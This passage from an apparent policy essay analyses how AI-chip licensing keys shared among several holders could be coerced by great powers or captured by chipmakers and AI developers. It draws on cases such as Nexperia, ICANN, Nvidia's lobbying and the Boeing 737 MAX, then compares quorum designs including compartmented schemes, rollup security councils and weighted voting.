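China has used its own chokepoints against the United States and its allies. In 2010 it appears to have withheld rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, from Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained. Japan released him. Drezner considers this a rare success that weakened China's leverage in the long run. Over the following decade, Japan financed a supplier in Australia and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90% to about 60%.

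In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China required export licences for several rare earths. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) reports that within weeks buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia were searching for supplies, and there was talk of cutting shifts at a handful of factories. That summer the United States lifted some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software, as part of a deal to restore the supply. Even the most powerful holder of a chip key would therefore make concessions under enough pressure.

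The dispute over Nexperia shows what can happen to a state between two great powers. Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars, is based in the Netherlands but owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm already under them. The next day the Dutch government took powers to overrule Nexperia's management, citing fears that the company would move technology and production to China. The government denied acting for the United States, though court papers recorded that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption.

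On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. The United States and China then settled much of the dispute without the Dutch government. After their presidents met at the end of October, China began to allow some exports and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

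A key holder could be caught between two powers, one demanding that it sign and the other that it refuse. Delay would often be its safest answer, but if chips lock by default, delay gives the second power what it wants. Companies that serve as holders or supply them could also face contradictory laws. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

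### Those who refused and those who found substitutes

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to remove Russia's internet domains, including .ru. ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the world's domain names and manages the key that authenticates the top of that system. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions. The same day, the EU announced it was excluding seven Russian banks from SWIFT, which also regarded itself as neutral.

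ICANN could refuse because the request came from Ukraine, which could not punish it, and no government with power over it had made the same demand. The United States had given up its contractual role in ICANN in 2016, and in April 2022 it exempted many internet services from its sanctions on Russia because it wanted ordinary Russians to stay online. The refusal shows that a body with a narrow, published mandate can turn down a sympathetic request in a crisis, and such a mandate would help a key holder under moral pressure from a friendly government. It doesn't show that ICANN could resist an American order, since ICANN is still subject to American law.

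Other targets complied or suffered at first, then reduced their dependence. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT. Chinese chipmakers who could not buy EUV machines bought more than $13 billion worth of ASML's older lithography machines between 2024 and early 2026. They used repeated exposures to make advanced chips, at higher cost and with more waste. The ICC moved its office computers from Microsoft to open-source software and found new banking and health insurance arrangements before the US sanctioned the whole court, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026).

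These targets had time, and most had money. Japan needed years to find other suppliers of rare earths, and China has needed years to make do with older machines. The organisations that gave in quickly, such as SWIFT and the European banks, were businesses for which one client or country was worth far less than access to the American market. The ICC's judges had strong professional reasons to hold out. A state with a chip key might have resources like Japan's or China's, but if its chips stopped within a week, it would have to decide as quickly as the banks did.

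### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to choose holders so that no single state can control enough of them to sign or to block signing. In the hypothetical list, A could easily pressure B and C. Together, the three could block signing in a 5-of-7 scheme, but in a 4-of-7 scheme they could neither sign nor block unless A also pressured D. Few rich states can resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing, and a state that is safe from one often depends on the other. Any list of suitable holders also goes out of date with each new trade dispute.

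Keeping the signing hardware on the holder's own soil prevents the simplest kind of seizure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, SWIFT found American demands for data especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. It later stopped sending messages between European banks to Virginia, but the United States pressed the EU until the two signed an agreement in 2010 that restored access. Wherever the hardware is, a great power can also put pressure on officials with foreign bank accounts, or on a holder whose equipment needs updates from abroad.

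Holders could promise to support any holder that a great power punished. If five supporters shared a loss of 10, each would lose 2, which might be less than the harm the wrongful signature would do to them. The great power can undermine the promise by threatening the supporters too, as Rubio did when he said he would sanction organisations that worked with the ICC. After the United States sanctioned the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, Japan's foreign ministry called the measures "very unfortunate" and stressed that it was communicating with the countries concerned. The court's registrar has urged the EU to prepare its blocking mechanism, the same kind of protection that failed in 2018. A useful pledge would need money set aside in advance and trade retaliation that took effect without a new vote.

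A waiting period between a signature and its effect would give other holders time to notice coercion, and the coerced holder a chance to withdraw. It would suit rule changes, for which a month's delay does little harm, but not operating licences in Petrie's design, because each licence is issued in response to a fresh random number from the chip. With a 30-day wait, the chip would need at least 30 days of usage allowance, which gives up most of the protection of short licences. Waiting also doesn't help when the great power wants a holder to refuse to sign. And pressure can outlast any reasonable delay. The campaign against the ICC had lasted 20 months by the time the United States sanctioned the court itself, and Washington's deadlines of 150 and 180 days are meant to make waiting uncomfortable.

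All four defences assume that the great power needs the holders to sign, but it may not if it also controls the companies that design the chips. Since Petrie's chips accept only the keys wired into them, a government could order its designers to put a different set of keys in the next generation, or add one key that works alone. Chips already in use would still require the old quorum, but they would matter less each year. The government could also stop selling chips to a holder that refused to sign. The US Commerce Department said on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The restriction was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there, but the same measure would work against a key holder.

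The other holders could ask to inspect the designs and test samples, or insist on a second security processor from a rival bloc, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. They might also have leverage elsewhere in the supply chain. American designers need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and materials that China refines, so those suppliers could refuse to help make any chip that lacks the agreed keys. The Match Act shows a weakness in that plan, since the United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain its technology. China is harder to pressure this way, but it could use its leverage to demand a privileged key of its own.

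Time does not clearly favour the weaker holders. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites estimates that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He warns that the concentration of chipmaking that would make a licensing scheme possible may not last that long. If it fades, the designing state will have less power to coerce the others, but more chips will come from factories that never installed the lock.

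## How chipmakers and AI developers capture a key-holding body

A bribe or a threat usually secures a particular signature, but capture lasts longer because it changes whom a key-holding body listens to, who works for it and what it considers reasonable. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A licensing rule, for instance, can keep new competitors out. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

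Stigler recommended inferring a law's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture more narrowly, as deliberate action by an industry that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. To show that capture has happened, an investigator must define the public interest in a way that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

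A regulator can make a decision that benefits an industry without having been captured by it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations, and scholars long cited this as capture. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* reports that a later study found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations, and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Similarly, if the holders of a chip key renewed every licence on time, chipmakers would gain, but so would hospitals and everyone else who uses the chips.

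The public interest is usually the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could take it from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. A treaty that set up a chip key could provide a similar standard if it stated which chips may run and on what conditions, rather than merely promising safe and beneficial AI.

Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the benefit of a scheme to the public, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the public is still better off with the scheme than without it, and strong if it is not. In the simplest case, capture becomes strong when

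B − K − C < 0

If a scheme has a benefit of 10 and a burden of 3, the public still gains 3 when capture destroys 4 of the benefit, but is worse off than with no scheme when capture destroys 8. Moss and Carpenter suspect that the second outcome, called strong capture, is rare. A chip key might be an exception, because one secret exemption for a reckless developer could destroy most of the benefit while every other chip owner still bore the burden.

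### What AI policy experts have seen

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. The table lists the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often and how each might affect a chip key.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Possible effect on a chip key |
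|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 | Holders consider only rules that the firms already follow |
| Advocacy: lobbying and private meetings | 13 | A government tells its holder to sign |
| Academic capture: funding and employing researchers | 10 | Outside experts vouch for a weak lock |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Holders never hear of a flaw |
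| Status: deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | Officials hesitate to contradict a chief executive |
| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 | The press treats a refused licence as sabotage |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts therefore show what informed outsiders noticed, and are weak evidence of how often each channel succeeds. No interviewee thought that companies were trying to shape the structure of governing bodies, but few such bodies existed in early 2024.

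Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched more broadly. They looked through news articles about major AI events for methods of influence and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The list shows what to look for, but by itself it can't show that these methods changed any policy, which Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

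### Facts, staff and money

To decide on a licence, key holders would need to know what a chip can do, whether its lock still works and what a data centre is using it for. The chipmaker or the developer would usually know these things first. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical check. A company can influence a decision through the information it provides, even without lying. If it says a flaw will take a year to fix, and nobody on the holders' staff can judge whether three months would be enough, the holders will probably extend the old rules for a year.

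Sharing the key doesn't protect against errors in technical reports if the holders all rely on the same source. If each of seven holders has a one-in-five chance of missing an error, the chance that five or more miss it is about 0.5% when they check independently, but 20% when they all rely on the chipmaker's test results.

Scholars disagree about whether dividing authority among several regulators protects against capture. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that several regulators are harder to capture than one, because each knows less and has less freedom to favour an industry. Moss and Carpenter report that work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggests division can make capture easier in a complex industry, because smaller agencies with less expertise depend more on industry insiders. Chip security is complex enough for this to apply, unless the key holders pool their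 engineers.

Companies don't seem to swamp regulators with technical material in public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. But the study counted citations, and a chipmaker's advantage lies mostly in unpublished test data and private conversations.

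Companies can gain influence over a key-holding body through its staff. Many engineers who understand chip security learned it at a chip company and could earn more by going back. An official who hopes to return may be reluctant to demand an expensive redesign, and one who has just left the industry may sincerely believe the redesign is unnecessary. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. The interviewees disagreed about how serious the problem was in 2024, but some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

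Money can have a similar effect without anyone changing jobs. If a key-holding body were funded by a fee for each licence it issued, every refusal would reduce its budget. Companies can also pay for staff that a government cannot afford, as some already have done for technical advisers in Congress. The outside experts a body might consult often have ties to the industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

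### Lobbying the governments behind the holders

A company can influence a key holder indirectly, by persuading the government that instructs the holder. Recent disputes in Washington show how hard chipmakers are willing to work to persuade a government.

The Gain AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers the chance to buy AI chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. According to The Business Times, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with the White House's support, that got it removed from that year's defence bill. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the bill's sponsor, Jim Banks, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it detrimental. The $5 million figure cannot be checked against public filings, because American companies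 report their total lobbying spending and the subjects they lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each bill.

Nvidia clearly acted to get the measure removed. It is harder to show that Nvidia caused the removal, since the White House also wanted it removed, or that the removal harmed the public. The measure might have slowed China's progress in AI, or encouraged China to build its own chips sooner. The episode is good evidence of influence, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

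The dispute over the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are, centered on whether those checks were technically feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could comply, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment or confirm his account, Infobae reports.

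Other evidence casts doubt on the association's claim. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, says Nvidia had described software location checks as "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations wanted proof, before the law took effect, that the technology worked at a global scale. Such proof would be hard to provide without first deploying the technology globally.

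The public and private statements could both be true, because locating a willing customer's chips is much easier than locating chips that a smuggler is hiding. But if Foster's account is accurate, a legislator who heard only the association's public statement got a gloomier assessment than Nvidia's own. Key holders who asked a chipmaker whether it could strengthen a lock might also get a gloomier answer than the company's own assessment.

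Nvidia has since changed its position. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. In November 2026 it made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, while Congress was examining its compliance with export controls, it announced the wider requirement for some overseas cloud companies. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

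An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, as TecnoAndroid explains in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, the system can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will verify locations. It also has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

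This reversal suggests that political pressure can overcome an industry's resistance fairly quickly. It could also make public officials more dependent on Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has extremely limited resources. The bureau will therefore be tempted to accept what Nvidia's system reports. If key holders used the same system to decide on licences, Nvidia would supply most of the evidence about its own chips.

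AI developers and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others with more than $100 million in pledges, opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Such spending could affect control of a shared key when a new government replaces its country's representative. But the two funds disagree about regulation, so a key-holding body would probably face competing demands from the industry.

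### Licences for everyone, or only for the leaders

A chipmaker earns money by selling chips, so it would want licences to be cheap, quick and almost automatic. A leading AI developer earns money by having better models than its rivals, so it might welcome strict licensing tests that it could pass and they could not. Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of rules corrosive capture and the exclusion of competitors entry-barrier capture. They think corrosive capture is now probably much more common.

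A quorum protects differently against chipmakers and AI developers. If chips stay locked unless five of seven holders sign a licence, a chipmaker needs five compliant holders to get an improper licence, while a developer needs only three to block a rival's. However, the holders would sign licences every day, so the chipmaker might only have to make them careless, while the three holders helping the developer would have to give a reason for refusing.

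Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI rules against competitors. One thought developers were not yet trying this because they had not successfully commercialised their products. Another thought regulatory barriers made no difference when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason has become outdated since early 2024, because the leading developers now have large revenues to protect.

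*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, but that large ones have often turned existing regulatory structures to their advantage. A chip key system would be one of these structures once it took effect. Chip buyers have also supported at least one measure that would have favored them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, which would have given them access to Nvidia's chips before Chinese customers, though they may also have agreed with its security aims.

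A leading developer could more easily exclude rivals if licences depended on a judgement of whether a company was responsible. It could offer its own safety procedures as the standard, and smaller companies might be unable to afford them even if their models were safe. Conditions that holders can measure, such as the number of chips in a cluster, make this harder, but they are cruder and may miss a dangerous project that uses few chips.

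### The company that installs the keys

A company can bypass the key holders and their governments, rather than influence them, if it controls the factory step that puts the keys into the chip. Petrie's design stores the public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set by the pattern the factory prints on the silicon. Whoever prepares that pattern therefore decides whose signatures the chip accepts.

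A company could choose to add a second key that works alone, or a government could order it to. The company could instead require its own signature in addition to the quorum's, perhaps because it already signs all its products' firmware. The effects on a 5-of-7 key would be as follows.

| Company's key | Who can sign | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any five holders | Any three holders |
| A second key that works alone | Any five holders, or the company | Any three holders, but only if the company refuses too |
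| A signature required in addition to the quorum's | Any five holders together with the company | Any three holders, or the company |

In the second row, the chip would still run even if all seven holders refused. Raising the quorum to six or seven would make no difference to the company and would only slow the holders' decisions.

The company could also install the right keys but write firmware that skips the check in a test mode or keeps the chip's usage allowance from falling. Ansari considers the performance counters in today's chips the weakest basis for a lock, because firmware can access them and engineers designed them for debugging. FlexHEG's separate guarantee processor would be easier to shield, but it creates a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are hard for a thief to defeat one by one, but the designer could put the same flaw in every block.

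A chipmaker that did this deliberately would risk prosecution and losing its customers, and quite a few engineers might know about it. An accident seems more likely. The company might keep a test key to diagnose faulty chips and forget to remove it, much as nobody withdrew Sky Mavis's permission to sign for Axie DAO.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Key holders without enough engineers might let the chipmaker certify its own key installation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new airliner designs, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but in 2009 Boeing joined a programme that let it select and manage them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

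The 737 MAX shows how such delegation can grow. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a pilot's command. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this test and that Boeing did not tell the FAA about it.

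In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had a commercial reason to draw little attention to the software, because it had agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' aircraft by $1 million each if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Faulty sensor data set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

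Part of this was deception, which can also mislead an uncaptured regulator. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Other findings look more like capture. The House committee reported that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who feared that debris from a failed engine could cut the aircraft's rudder cables. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure. But Congress had also pushed the FAA towards delegation, most recently in a law enacted just over three weeks before the first crash.

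The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. It may not delegate decisions on certain new and critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and their managers face penalties for interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. The FAA may not reward its own staff for meeting a manufacturer's schedule. In 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and redundancy rankings.

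The FAA also took back a task that closely resembles issuing chip licences. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks, which let FAA inspectors compare the company's work with their own.

The precedent of the Boeing 737 MAX applies well to the installation of chip keys. In both cases, a small public body faces a company that knows the product far better and has deadlines to meet. But a crash is impossible to overlook, and the 346 deaths brought reform within two years of the second accident. A chip with a hidden key would run like any other, so a failure of oversight might continue for years. The FAA could also ground the whole fleet with one order, whereas key holders could not switch off a chip that no longer depended on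 them.

Several key holders might notice what a single agency misses, but the Boeing 737 MAX case is only modest support for this. Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the plane. They acted independently only after the second crash, when China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March.

### Keeping the body independent

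Shutting companies out would be a mistake, because they know things that nobody else does. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. McCarty's analysis suggests that even rules that favour an industry may sometimes be the best available, if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation. Public bodies also have their own interests, so a chipmaker that objects to them will sometimes be right. A security ministry with a share of the key may want to exempt its own laboratories or hold back a foreign rival, and a regulator may exaggerate a danger to protect its budget.

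The holders therefore need enough expertise to judge what the companies tell them. Moss and Carpenter report that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that oversees gun dealers, and found that the more independent agencies had built up their own scientific competence. The holders of a chip key would likewise need engineers who can test a lock without the manufacturer's help. A joint laboratory would be cheapest, but a company that influenced it would influence every holder, so two laboratories in rival blocs would be safer. The rudder-cable dispute suggests that specialists' written objections should also go to all the holders, so that one manager can't suppress them.

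A levy on chip sales could pay for this. If chipmakers sold a million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, a levy of 0.1% would raise $30 million, enough for about 120 engineers at $250,000 each. The amount should not depend on how many licences the holders approve. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges drug companies a fee for each application whether or not it approves the drug. But Congress must renew those fees every five years, and the agency negotiates review deadlines with the industry before each renewal. A levy written into a treaty would give companies fewer chances to bargain.

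Cooling-off periods would stop officials from moving straight to a company they had overseen, and engineers arriving from a company could stay out of decisions about its products for a similar time. Wei and colleagues warn that such limits can deprive governments of expertise they need. Few engineers understand these locks, and an unpaid two-year ban would deter many of them. Paying people during the ban would cost more but lose fewer recruits. Payment would do little about officials who share the industry's outlook, a problem that many interviewees considered largely intractable.

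The factory step needs a separate check, since honest and expert holders can still be bypassed there. Inspectors could take finished chips at random and test whether they have the right keys. If a fraction f of the chips are wrong, a sample of m chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>

If 1% of chips are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a company made only 100 special chips among a million, a sample of that size would have a 3% chance of including one. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for every printing pattern and every batch of silicon.

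A more basic limit is that inspectors can't rule out a secret second key by testing the chips from outside. They can confirm that a chip accepts the quorum's signature and rejects a random forgery, but to test for a second key they would need a signature made with it. To check for one without that signature, they would have to review the design before production, watch the factory prepare the pattern, then cut open some finished chips and compare the circuits with the approved design. Probably few laboratories outside the industry could do this work for the most advanced chips.

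## Rules for choosing and grouping key holders

A plain quorum requires a certain number of signatures, no matter whose they are. If any seven of nine holders are enough, two allied blocs with six holders between them need to bribe only one more official. Membership rules can restrict whose signatures count, either by requiring certain groups to take part or by limiting who may become a holder.

### Requiring signatures from every group

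States that distrust each other can each require some signatures from their own side. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. The action cannot go ahead without two Americans, however many Russians agree. Simmons calls this a compartmented scheme. He presented the idea in 1988 while working at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

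One way to build such a scheme is to choose random numbers that add up to the private key and give one to each bloc. If the key is 7 and there are three blocs, the numbers might be 4, 12 and −9. Each bloc then divides its number among its three members with a line, as in the earlier example, so that any two can recover it. The key is still a weighted sum of shares, so threshold signatures work as before and the chip checks one ordinary signature.

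It can be hard for rivals to agree on who should hand out the key shares. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, call earlier schemes "autocratic" because they all relied on one party, trusted by every participant, to choose the secret. Their protocol doesn't need such a party.

If nine holders are split evenly among three blocs, a 7-of-9 quorum lets two whole blocs sign with a single defector from the third. Nine of the 36 possible groups of seven have this makeup. A compartmented rule, which requires two of the three members of each bloc, would block all nine.

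| Rule | Fewest holders who can sign | Fewest holders who can block | Defectors that two blocs need from the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 7 | Any 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 in every bloc | 6 | 2 from the same bloc | 2 |
| 2 of 3 in any two blocs | 4 | 4, two from each of two blocs | 0 |

Suppose two blocs have already agreed on a wrongful rule, and each member of the third independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. The two blocs succeed 27% of the time under the plain quorum and 2.8% of the time under the compartmented rule. If all nine holders are independent, the compartmented rule is slightly riskier, at about 0.002% instead of 0.0003%, because six signatures can be enough.

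The compartmented rule still gives each bloc a veto, which any two of its members can exercise by refusing. Rivals would probably want this veto, but if chips lock by default, it lets each of them shut down everyone's chips. Simmons also allows for schemes that need only some of the compartments. Requiring majorities in any two blocs removes the single-bloc veto but lets two blocs act without the third.

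Compartments do little against the bribery that Dal Bó describes. In the earlier example, where a harmful rule costs each holder $1 billion, a buyer who already has two blocs needs one more signature under the plain quorum. It can pay two members of the third bloc $1 million each, because neither signature is then decisive. Under the compartmented rule, it pays all three members, which costs $3 million. If every member of each bloc had to sign, the price would be about $3 billion, but one absent official could then block any decision.

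### Limits on the seats a bloc can have

With n key holders and a quorum of t, a bloc with c seats cannot sign alone if c is less than t, and cannot block alone if c is at most n − t. With nine holders and a quorum of five, capping each bloc at four seats prevents both. With a quorum of seven, the cap must be two, so the nine seats must come from at least five blocs. There may not be five separate blocs with much stake in AI.

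A cap on each bloc doesn't stop blocs from combining. Two blocs of four hold eight of the nine seats. The cap would again have to be two seats to prevent any two blocs from reaching a quorum of five.

Someone also has to decide which holders belong to the same bloc, and alliances can shift during a chip's lifetime. A cap on seats per country or per employer is easier to apply, though it misses alliances. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1*, which governs a group that can change the software of a blockchain network, gives each participant one key. ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses, used a looser test to fill the last three of its eight council seats. It considered the diversity of jurisdictions, along with candidates' past activity, voting support and financial stake.

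### Outsiders who can block

Another approach reserves enough seats for outsiders that they can stop the most powerful participant. Rollups are networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and then record the results on it. Many have a security council, a group of people and organisations that share a multisignature and can replace the rollup's software in an emergency. The research group L2BEAT rates rollups' decentralisation in stages.

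According to the documentation of Base, a rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, a rollup can reach Stage 1 only if the group that approves its upgrades has at least eight participants and a quorum of at least 75%. Enough participants to block the quorum must also come from outside the operator, which means at least three outsiders in a group of eight with a quorum of six. Base's council consists of Coinbase and 11 outside members.

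L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) compares five councils, one of which no longer exists.

| Council | Quorum for emergency upgrades | Fewest who can block | How members got their seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | Token holders elect them for one year |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | Elections, with one-year terms |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | No elections or fixed rotation |
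| Taiko | 7 of 9 | 3 | The company behind the rollup chose them |
| Scroll (dissolved) | 9 of 12 | 4 | The company behind the rollup chose them |

Optimism's council cannot change the software without a second signature from a foundation, and Celo's council needs one from a company called cLabs. Both are compartmented schemes with two groups, so the foundation or company can veto any change.

Guaranteeing outsiders a blocking minority among the key holders protects against collusion among insiders and capture by the operator. If outsiders block a rollup's upgrade, the old software keeps running, so a similar veto for a chip key would suit rule changes much better than daily licences.

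L2BEAT has also tried to limit the harm that an inactive council can do. Under the rules in its *Stage 1 requirements update*, blocking users' withdrawals indefinitely should require compromising at least 75% of the council, except in the case of bugs. A further proposal, the "walkaway test", would require this guarantee to hold even if the council never acted again. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* objects that such a strict test belongs at a later stage. A chip that locks by default would fail the test by design. A flexHEG chip with a permissive baseline ruleset might pass it for ordinary work, though not for frontier research.

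### Double majorities

A double majority counts the same votes in two ways, and both counts must succeed. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote, adopts most laws this way. At least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Any thirteen states can therefore block a law. Four or more states can also block it if they represent more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy cannot block a law by themselves, even though they have nearly half of the EU's population.

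The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, bases its voting rule on groups instead of populations. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 vote, two thirds means ten votes, so at least three must come from each group. The majority requirement raises that minimum to four, so four members of one group can block a decision. Without it, blocking would take five members.

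That small change in numbers prevents one group from deciding with the help of a minority of the other. It would help most where the two groups have opposed interests, such as states that make AI chips and states that only buy them.

Holders of a chip key could adopt the EU's method by counting computing power as well as holders. A rule change might need five of nine holders who together have 65% of the governed chips. A state with 40% of the chips could then block a change alone, but no single state could pass one. The chip would check two signatures, one from any five holders and one from a second key whose shares were allotted in proportion to computing power. The holders would have to redistribute those shares as data centres opened and closed. A state could also gain votes by building more data centres, which would encourage the race that the scheme may be meant to slow.

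### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American member, began with 61%. The Western European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%.

Comsat, the largest member, could not take important decisions alone, because a measure needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than Comsat held. Even with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, Comsat needed another four points from Western Europe, which could therefore block a measure only if its members stayed united. This rule guaranteed the smaller members a say without naming any bloc. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

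*lit review of some international organisations* points out that the United States accepted these limits although it could have set up a satellite system alone. Intelsat is therefore an encouraging precedent for a state that leads in AI, and several writers have discussed it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recommends considering it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but does not claim that such a project is the right approach or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

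Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a specific proposal, with a draft treaty. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Votes would depend on investment, and the United States would hold 52% of them.

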